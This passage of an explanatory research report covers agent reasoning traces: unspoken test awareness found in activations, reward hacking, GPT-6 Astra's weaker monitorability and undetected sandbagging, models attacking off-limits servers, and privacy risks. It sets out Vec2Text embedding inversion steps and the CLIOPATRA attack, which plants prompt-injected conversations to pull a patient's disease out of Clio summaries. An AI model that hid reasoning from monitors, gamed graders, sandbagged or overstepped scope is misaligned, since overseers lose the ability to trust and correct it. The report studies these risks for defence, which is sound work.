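The cue-following rate is the share of answers that take the side the cue favours. The verbalised commitment rate is the share of those answers whose reasoning includes an explicit decision to tailor the answer. If half of all answers follow the cue and 60% of those include such a decision, the rate of unverbalised adoption, meaning answers that follow the cue without one, is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

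All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than from a user message, and also when they had to infer the preference. Unverbalised adoption (following the cue without stating the decision) was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unverbalised adoption rose for user messages.

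These figures may overstate how much the models left unsaid. Each question had two predefined sides, and only 43% to 58% of answers followed the cue, so some may have matched it by chance. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the same model had been noncommittal without the cue. That excludes opinions the model would have given anyway, but not chance matches. If models ignored tool results more often than user messages, that would also produce some of the gap.

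Even so, an analyst who wants to know why an agent did something should check the files and messages the agent had recently opened as well as the reasoning just before the action, especially if that reasoning doesn't refer to them.

### Turning activations into text

A hint test can detect only the omission of something the researchers planted. To find other things that a model leaves out, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examined activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each token. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model:

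1. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards both for reducing the difference between the original and the reproduction.

The quality of the reproduction is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

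A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score does not measure whether a description is true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the score rose.

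Descriptions can change how an analyst interprets a trace. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to the output, also found that the earlier answer outweighed the tool's. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't think it had planned to deceive. Without the descriptions, an analyst might well put this trace in a cluster of deceptive reports.

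### Unspoken awareness of being tested

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

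To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a model grade the description for each token. A transcript counted as aware if any description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the model's grades matched theirs on 97%. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, the evaluated model never wrote about being tested. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

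Nobody can check these results against what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction under three changes:

- **Setting:** it was generally higher in evaluations than in ordinary use.
- **Steering:** adding numbers to the activations that push the model towards treating its situation as a test raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting them lowered it.
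- **Realism:** rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests lowered it or left it the same, although several of the differences were within the noise.

This is good evidence that the measure responds to something like test awareness, but much weaker evidence of how often a model is aware. Because one description out of 50 is enough to mark a transcript as aware, a grader that wrongly accepted one description in 1,000 would still mark about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). The measure can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had written down, because it covered only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. The definition of awareness is also broad enough to include "consistent with swebench task format", although recognising a benchmark's format is different from suspecting a trap.

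A model may also represent a test without acting on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for an effect on behaviour in a smaller experiment, in which a user asked for a random odd number but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of the activation at one token of the formula. They then turned both versions of the description back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, while adding a random vector had less effect.

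An edit like this provides the kind of evidence needed to support a claim about an internal process. However, small changes to the prompt could alter the behaviour, and it apparently didn't occur through Anthropic's public interface.

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about Korean history included a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable. A description may also contain the verbaliser's own guesses. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token trace would produce some 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer traces impractical. Outside analysts can't use the method on closed models because they have no access to the activations.

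Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that agents could search and cluster these descriptions. The clusters would need the same checks as clusters of reasoning text, because a verbaliser that repeats a mistake could produce similar descriptions.

### How training changes what a model writes

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and the model becomes more likely to do whatever earned high scores. The grader is often another language model. If the grader can read the model's reasoning and gives lower scores to attempts that mention cheating, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

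OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the models' reasoning during part of the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that this was unlikely to have done much damage, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. OpenAI's main evidence was that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that a standard measure of how much the models' reasoning revealed stayed fairly constant through the affected training. This evidence removed about 80% of the reviewer's added concern about deploying the models.

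The remaining concern is that the grading may have suppressed rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be only 15 attempts in a million, far too few to show up in a comparison of average scores. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) But training a leading model involves so many attempts that even this might teach it to leave such statements out. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying.

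Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger share of its training, letting graders see the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 is also the model with the unspoken test awareness, although nothing shows that the two are connected. Redwood Research's earlier post on Anthropic's errors, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding the problem. Evidently, even specialists can't tell from the outside whether graders have shaped a model's reasoning.

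Training can also make a model's reasoning stop matching its actions even when no grader reads the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of UK AISI, trained models in a coding environment, where the models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring despite instructions not to. One model was trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original outputs. Its reasoning did not match its cheating, unlike that of a model trained without the penalty. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written while the rewards changed the actions. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on a comparison of two runs.

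These effects make it hard to interpret a cluster that shrinks from one model version to the next. Late in o3's capabilities training, 54.9% of its attempts at a test about falsifying logs contained metagaming, and 95.2% contained misaligned actions. In the released model, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Misaligned actions clearly became rarer, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them.

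### GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, its actions or both. It differs from faithfulness because reasoning can leave out a lot and still reveal a bad plan. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what it writes.

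OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with three monitors, one that reads only the reasoning, one that reads only the actions, and one that reads both. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's report of "significantly lower" results for the monitor that reads both, across most output lengths. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote so little that the reasoning-only monitor missed the misbehaviour. Astra could also underperform on purpose without being detected when instructed to. These tests mostly measure what Astra can do when pushed, and they don't show that it hides things in ordinary use.

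OpenAI doesn't know what caused Astra's increased control over its reasoning, but is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning was involved. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more work before writing anything (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI is "quite confident" that this architecture doesn't explain the increased control. Several of the experts who spoke to Fortune were more worried about the precedent for other companies. As recently as March, OpenAI had described models' limited control over their reasoning as "reassuring".

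Lower monitorability affects any count of failures that relies on reasoning text. OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue 54,218 internal coding tasks and judged misalignment from their reasoning. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol received 73. Astra would still have received about half as many flags if the two models had misbehaved equally often but Astra's reasoning had revealed it half as often.

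Tests of what the models do suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. On very hard hacking tasks, Sol attacked an off-limits server in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. But an analyst comparing a cluster's size across two models can't assume that both write about their reasoning equally openly.

### Why incomplete reasoning is still useful

Korbak and colleagues (2025), who included several OpenAI researchers, called monitoring reasoning text valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo notes. The main argument for its value is that models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token, so on a hard task it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text will therefore contain those results, even if it leaves out the model's reason for computing them.

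In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that GPT-4o could detect cheating by a more capable coding agent. It did much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

Gema and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from reading the reasoning. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna to score how far each response had been tailored to a user's preference, and measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen tailored response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen untailored one. Guessing would give 0.5, and Luna reached 0.71 to 0.73. Access to the reasoning contributed only 0.010 to 0.019 of that when the cue about the user's preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when it came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained slightly more from the reasoning in both cases (0.020 to 0.027).

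These results may differ because some behaviours require the agent to reason and others don't. Fooling a test suite usually takes several steps that the agent has to work out somewhere, whereas it can lean towards a user's politics without working anything out. Clusters of reasoning text are therefore probably better evidence about multi-step plans than about biases, habits and simple omissions such as an unsaved file.

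That advantage may not last. OpenAI reports that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models, and that UK AISI's tests suggest the length of such tasks may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so the risk of evasion may be largely limited to the growing range of tasks it can do without written reasoning.

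### From a cluster to a claim about the process

Suppose an analyst finds 40 failed runs in which the agents wrote that a grader would check only the total, then stopped without saving the report. The cluster could lead to four different claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agents wrote similar things about a grader. | Reading the members of the cluster in context |
| They made the same error. | Tool calls and outcomes showing that no agent saved the file, and recurrence on new tasks |
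| Expecting a check of the total alone caused the error. | Changing that expectation, with everything else the same, and seeing whether the agents save the file |
| The same internal process was at work in all 40. | Measurements of activations, with edits that change the behaviour in the same way across the runs |

The cluster alone supports the first claim if the traces are accurate, but some of the Hugging Face traces weren't. To test the claim about the cause, the analyst could tell some agents that the grader also checks for the file and give others an equally long but irrelevant message. If more agents in the first group save the file, the expectation probably mattered.

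The analyst could also replay a run, delete the sentence about the grader and let the agent continue. If the agent then saves the file, writing the sentence probably contributed to the error. If it still stops, the sentence may only have described something that had already determined the outcome, or may have been irrelevant.

Without such tests, even a very consistent cluster doesn't show what caused the behavior. In UK AISI's simulated hacking tasks, Astra frequently wrote that its environment might be fake, and it sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of the task. UK AISI can't yet tell whether the belief influenced the attacks, and is running further experiments. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrote that parts of a real environment were simulated, then overstepped their limits. If Astra did the same, its written doubts would not make a real attack less likely.

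The absence of a cluster is even weaker evidence. If no agent writes about being tested, the analyst can report only that the traces don't mention it, because Opus 4.6 showed signs of test awareness in runs where it wrote nothing about being tested.

An engineer can often fix a failure, for example by adding a reminder to save the file, without knowing what process inside the model caused it. The process matters more for predicting what an agent will do in untested conditions. An agent that lost track of the request will probably save its reports when the instructions are short and clear. An agent that saves files only when it expects a check may pass every test and then stop saving them in ordinary use.

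## Personal data in stored reasoning

The trace that shows an engineer why an agent never saved its report may also contain the name of every customer in sales.csv, because the contents of any file the agent opens end up in the trace. A user may also type an address into the request, and a command that prints a program's settings can return a password or an API key (a string of characters that gives access to an online service). The agent may then repeat any of this in its reasoning.

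Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of a sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude. The share may well be higher for agents, which can open files that their users haven't checked.

### How reasoning text repeats and infers private details

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep private details out of their reasoning when told to. They created profiles of 20 invented people, each with 26 details such as age and health conditions, and combined them with eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment. This gave 4,160 prompts, each about whether the agent should share one detail, such as the user's age, which a doctor needs but a restaurant doesn't. The instructions told the model to write placeholders instead of real values in its reasoning. GPT-4o mini then looked for real values in both the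 reasoning and the answer.

The eight reasoning models almost never followed the instruction to use placeholders. DeepSeek-R1 used one in about 5% of its reasoning texts, and the others did so in about 1% or fewer. Real personal details appeared in 19% of s1-32B's reasoning texts, 78% of s1.1-32B's, and about half of those from each of the other six models.

When Green and colleagues read a sample of these leaks, they classified about three-quarters as recollection, in which the model writes the value down ("The user's age is 34"). The test makes this likely because every prompt asks about a particular detail. An agent adding up a column of sales has less reason to write a customer's name. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary traces contain private data, but much better evidence that an instruction in the prompt doesn't prevent leaks.

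A model's reasoning can also reveal personal data that its final answer leaves out. When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the models' answers became more private, by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning texts that used a private detail rose by 12.35 points. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same pattern with confidential records about other people. Turning on reasoning reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked protected information from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked something in either the answer or the reasoning. Across the models tested, between 3% and 49% of replies revealed protected information only in the reasoning. Telling the models not to repeat personal data made no significant difference.

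Longer reasoning isn't always the cause of leaks, however. *Loose Lips* (2026) measured leaks in conversations between agents. Qwen3 8B had a leakage rate of 0.022 with reasoning and 0.018 without, but it also completed more of its task with reasoning (0.330 compared with 0.278). Leakage per unit of completed work was almost the same.

Reasoning text can also contain private facts that aren't in any file. An agent that sees weekly visits to a cancer clinic in a calendar may write that the user is having chemotherapy. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) warns that someone can reconstruct a sensitive attribute from details spread over several steps or agents, so a filter that checks each step separately may miss it.

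Filters are still worth using before storage. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared fixed rules, a simple word-based classifier, a model called GLiNER2 that labels items such as names, and language models acting as judges. Claude Opus found the largest share of leaks, while GLiNER2 gave the best protection when the scoring gave more weight to more serious kinds of data. Both had trouble with some models' reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1's.

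Filtering during a run can make the agent's answers less useful. When Green and colleagues replaced every private detail in the reasoning before the model wrote its answer, the answers became 3.13 points more private but 8.13 points less useful. Filtering a finished trace avoids this problem, but it can remove evidence of a failure. If an agent sent a report to the wrong customer and the filter replaces both names with "[name]", the mistake disappears from the trace. Numbered placeholders, such as "customer 1" and "customer 2", would keep the mistake visible.

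### Recovering text from embeddings

A team might delete the text of its traces and keep only the embeddings, on the assumption that nobody can read a list of 768 numbers. But an attacker who obtains an embedding can often reconstruct the text, which is known as embedding inversion. If **e** is the stolen vector and φ is the embedding model, the attacker wants the text x whose own embedding is most similar to it:

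x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), **e**)

Trying every possible text would take far too long. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a system called Vec2Text to approach the answer in stages:

1. **Guess.** A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings turns the stolen vector into a first guess.
2. **Embed.** The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model.
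3. **Compare.** The program calculates the difference between the two vectors.
4. **Correct.** A second trained model receives the guess, both vectors and the difference, and writes a better guess.
5. **Repeat.** The program embeds the new guess and continues until the similarity stops improving.

Suppose the original text was "Refund Ana Ruiz for order 4471". The first guess might be "Return the customer's order", with a similarity of 0.85. After a few corrections, the guess might be "Refund Anna Ruiz for order 4417", at 0.97. The attacker can measure this progress without seeing the original.

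In tests on 32-token Wikipedia passages, Vec2Text's first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, it recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, or 92.0% when it kept several candidates in each round. It did much worse on longer texts. With an OpenAI embedding model, it recovered 60.9% of texts of up to 32 tokens but only 8.0% of a set that averaged 81 tokens.

An attacker may be able to recover personal data without recovering the whole text. Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on clinical notes, cut to 32 tokens, in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with fake ones. It recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

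Single steps are usually the best unit for search, but they are also easier to reconstruct from their vectors because they are short. A vector for a whole 10,000-word trace probably reveals little of its wording, but it doesn't help much in finding a mistake.

Newer embedding models haven't solved the problem. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied Vec2Text to texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five corrections and no extra candidates. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters:

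| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (older, open) | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors, so a small group could do it. Recovery was worst for short pieces of code, which is slightly reassuring for coding agents. The health questions may have been easy to recover because many follow the same pattern ("What are the symptoms of..."). Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers.

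Other attacks need less preparation. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, recovered the key meaning of texts without training a separate system for each embedding model. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the Zero2Text method needs no training. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's embedding model to find which are closest to the stolen vector. All the reconstruction attacks that *Embedding Inference Attack* reviews require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors.

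Keeping the embedding model secret may not protect the stored text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method, vec2vec, that learns to translate vectors from one model's space into another's without any matching texts. It converts both kinds of vector into a shared form. Training requires that a vector translated there and back ends up where it started, and that both models' vectors for the same text look alike in the shared form. An attacker could then translate stolen vectors into the space of a familiar model and invert them there to recover the text. Any error in the translation would make the recovered text less accurate.

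### Defences for stored embeddings

The usual defence is to add random noise to each vector. In one of Morris and colleagues' tests, noise reduced the quality of search results by only 2% but cut the word overlap between the recovered and original texts to 13% of its previous level. Their attack included no step for removing the noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack with such a step, using a denoiser trained only on noisy vectors, so the earlier result probably overstates the protection.

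Another proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling each vector back to a length of 1. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) aims to protect sensitive words while keeping the embeddings useful. That goal is sensible for search, but it requires knowing which words are sensitive.

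The safest course is to remove names and credentials before embedding the text, and to restrict access to the vectors as strictly as access to the text. A team that deletes a trace but keeps its vectors may still hold the personal data.

### Clio's four safeguards

Clio, Anthropic's system for clustering conversations, is meant to let analysts see patterns without reading private details. It applies four safeguards in order:

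1. **Conversation summaries.** A model summarises each conversation under instructions to omit private information.
2. **Minimum sizes.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. **Cluster summaries.** A model describes each remaining cluster, again with instructions to omit private information.
4. **Audit.** A model reads the descriptions and removes every cluster whose description contains private information.

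Tamkin and colleagues measured leakage at three points in a run on 5,000 conversations. A model scored each text from 1 (details that identify one person or a small group) to 5 (nothing identifying). Texts that scored 1 or 2 counted as private, while a 3 was acceptable because it narrows the possibilities only to a few thousand people. About 10% of raw conversations were private, compared with about 1.5% of conversation summaries. No cluster summaries were private, and almost all scored 5. Nobody measured the separate effects of the minimum sizes or the final audit.

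The drop from 10% to 1.5% suggests that the first safeguard removes most private details. The result for cluster summaries is less conclusive because there were few of them. In their cost estimate, Tamkin and colleagues assume 100 conversations per cluster. At that size, 5,000 conversations would produce 50 summaries, and even if none of them contained private details, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

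The scoring model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples. However, the private examples were harmless cluster descriptions with added invented details, such as names and addresses. This tests whether the model can detect obvious identifiers, but not combinations of ordinary facts that identify someone.

### An attack with planted conversations

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio has no formal privacy guarantee and its safeguards depend on models following instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to make the models ignore those instructions. They ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 public conversations plus one from an invented patient. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

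The attacker planted 49 conversations that mentioned the known facts, so that they would cluster with the patient's. They also contained prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model is supposed to analyse. These instructed one model to leave the planted text unchanged and another to include the patient's disease in the cluster summary. To hide individuals, Clio discarded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, so it kept this one only if the patient's conversation joined the planted ones. The rule therefore helped the attacker confirm that the right person was in the cluster.

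Annamalai and colleagues repeated this for 100 invented patients. When Clio ran on Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65 of them and was right for all but one. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, the attacker named a disease for only 17 patients but was right every time. Larger collections made the attack harder. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, it worked on only 2% of patients, even when the attacker knew five symptoms.

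In a test across four families of models, the attack extracted the disease from 163 cluster summaries, and the auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names and only common medical conditions. On Clio's scale, many of those scores were probably close to correct, since thousands of people may share an age, a gender and a disease. The summaries were revealing because the attacker already knew something about the patient, and an auditor that reads only the summary can't take that knowledge into account.

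Credentials are a clearer case. In a separate test with Claude models, the attacker recovered the API key from 56 of 100 invented conversations about building an app. Each user had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made it more likely to survive summarisation. The result still matters because many agents handle keys, and a single leaked key can do a lot of damage.

Annamalai and colleagues did not attack the live system. They report that Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and is exploring better filters. They also report that an outside audit in August 2026 failed to identify any users, but argue that it didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations. Kairouz also helped develop Urania, an alternative to Clio. Outsiders usually can't add runs to a company's internal tests, but agents read websites and emails that outsiders write, so an instruction planted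 there could enter a trace as a tool result.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. Suppose x and x′ are two collections that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

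A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and a summary has a 10% chance of mentioning a disease when a patient's record is left out, including the record can raise that chance to at most about 27% (plus δ). This limit holds whatever an attacker already knows.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, developed a system like Clio with this guarantee. It summarises and embeds conversations in the usual way, but then adds random noise at several stages:

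1. A private version of k-means produces cluster centres, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
2. The program adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that fall below a minimum.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
4. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and selects the highest.
5. A language model writes the cluster's summary from those keywords alone.

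The model that writes the summary never receives a conversation, so a prompt injection can't make it copy one. Even if an injection manipulates the model that picks keywords, that model can only choose from the list.

The cost is a large loss of detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio. Topic coverage is the share of the copy's topics that Urania also found, and the total ε here includes 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for creating the keyword list:

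| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topic coverage | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | – | 0.907 | – |
| Very low | 17 | 0.723 | about 3,700 |
| Low | 14 | 0.461 | about 3,300 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.271 | – |
| High | 5 | 0.078 | about 300 |

Raising the privacy setting from "very low" to "low" removed 11% of the clusters but reduced topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't determine which. Even the "high" setting gives a fairly weak formal guarantee, since its bound is a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

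A language model preferred Urania's summaries to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania, using a list of diseases as its keywords. At ε = 25, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models. At ε = 50, it was between 58% and 100%. The formal guarantee provides almost no protection at either setting (e²⁵ is about 72 billion), so any protection in this test came from how the noise happened to affect this attack.

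Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a person with several conversations in the collection. For someone with ten, the guarantee is closer to 10ε than to ε, and an agent's user could easily generate ten runs in a day. Despite these limits, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google using Urania to study requests to its image generator. Formal privacy guarantees are still unusual, though. *SHIP* (2026), which compares systems that have them, left out most other methods because they have none.

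### Why these protections hide rare failures

Minimum cluster sizes remove rare failures, which are often the ones safety analysts care about most. CAISI found seven successful cases of cheating in about 2,490 software repair runs. A minimum of 50 would have hidden all seven, even if they had formed a cluster of their own. In ProbeAgent's main collection, 883 failures were in 204 groups of two or more, so at most nine groups could have had 50 members. The same minimum would have removed at least 556 of the collection's 565 groups.

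Under differential privacy, a system cannot reliably report a failure that occurs in a single run. If the system would never report the failure without that run, the first term on the right of the formula is zero, so the chance of reporting it with the run is at most δ. Annamalai and colleagues set δ to one in 100,000.

Noise can also hide failures that occur several times. At Urania's high privacy setting, the noise added to each keyword count has a standard deviation of about 7. Suppose 12 of the sampled runs in a large cluster have the keyword "password" because the agent exposed a password. With 200 keywords on the list, noise alone would give about ten of the others a count of 12 or more. An analyst couldn't tell which of these keywords pointed to a real problem.

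A team can reduce the conflict by treating test runs and customers' runs differently. Tests with invented files and accounts contain no customer data, so the team can study the smallest clusters of test traces without these protections. For customers' runs, a few authorised people could examine the rare cases and rebuild each one as a new task with invented data. If the agent makes the same error on the new task, other engineers can study that trace instead of the customer's.

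## How long reasoning is kept and who may read it

Analysts want to keep traces for a long time, because an error may take months to recur, and to keep them complete, because the cause often comes long before the symptom. But under data protection principles, companies should hold less personal data, delete it sooner and let fewer people read it. A team can recreate a rare failure with synthetic data only while it still has the original trace.

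A deletion schedule can erase reasoning traces before investigators get them. The attack examined in the Hugging Face inquiry ended on July 13, 2026, but the outside researchers got their nearly complete set of traces only on their last visit, which Wijk and colleagues date to August 15 and 16. If OpenAI had deleted every trace after 30 days, a common period for customers' data, none would have been left after August 12. The schedule for customers didn't apply because these traces came from OpenAI's own tests, but in an inquiry into a customer's agent, the traces could easily be deleted before investigators obtained them.

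### What the providers keep

Most developers reach a commercial model through its API, which lets their programs send it requests. OpenAI keeps two kinds of records from these requests: abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses, and "application state", which is the data a feature needs stored to work.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a 30-day limit for ordinary API inputs and outputs. A newer page, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, states that Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. The two are hard to reconcile, so a customer that needs certainty should check its contract. The periods for other records vary a lot:

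| Record | Provider | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring logs | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and safety |
| Responses stored by the newer Responses API | OpenAI | At least 30 days by default |
| Hosted agents, evaluations, fine-tuning jobs, vector stores | OpenAI | Until the customer deletes them |
| Transcripts of hosted agents | Anthropic | Until the customer deletes them |
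| Prompts and outputs flagged as policy violations | Anthropic | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for flagged chats | Anthropic | Up to 7 years |
| Data sent in with feedback | Anthropic | 5 years |
| Compliance records of Claude Code and Cowork sessions on users' machines | Anthropic | 6 years by default |

An ordinary prompt is usually deleted within weeks, but an agent's trace can stay for years because nobody thought to remove it. OpenAI's stored responses evidently include the reasoning, in a form that customers can't read. When a later request refers to a stored response, OpenAI's newer models continue from their earlier reasoning.

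### Zero data retention

Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider doesn't store the prompt or the response after returning the response. Customers need the provider's approval, and the agreements exclude much of what agents do. Anthropic's hosted agents aren't eligible unless the customer hosts them itself. Running code in Anthropic's containers, which can keep data for up to 30 days, isn't eligible either. Anthropic doesn't block these customers from using ineligible features, so a team can start storing traces with Anthropic without noticing.

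Anthropic and OpenAI keep some records even for eligible features. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days of retention for its most capable models, which it calls "Covered Models". By November, these were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many stored requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through.

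By default, no Anthropic employee can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in cases such as an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers who can't accept these retention terms can temporarily use Fable with zero retention for internal applications. Anthropic plans to move them to a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

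In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agrees that serious risks can emerge over many interactions, such as when an agent keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. But it takes a different approach, called Private Safety Processing, which lets automated systems examine related interactions while the customer controls the stored content or the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of a suspected problem.

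OpenAI's terms let it withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs that people don't normally read. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep flagged content and have people read it.

A category and a severity, like a pass rate, aren't enough to work out why something went wrong. The customer still has the tool calls and results and can share them, but it can't read the raw reasoning. After a zero-retention run, that reasoning may remain only in an encrypted copy held by the customer, which the provider can't access unless the customer sends it back.

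### Reasoning that customers can return but not read

An agent often needs its earlier reasoning for the next step. If the provider doesn't store it, the customer has to carry it between requests:

1. The model writes reasoning text and issues a tool call.
2. The provider encrypts the reasoning and returns it with the tool call.
3. The customer's program runs the tool, then sends back the result, the conversation so far and the encrypted reasoning.
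4. The provider decrypts the reasoning, and the model continues from it.

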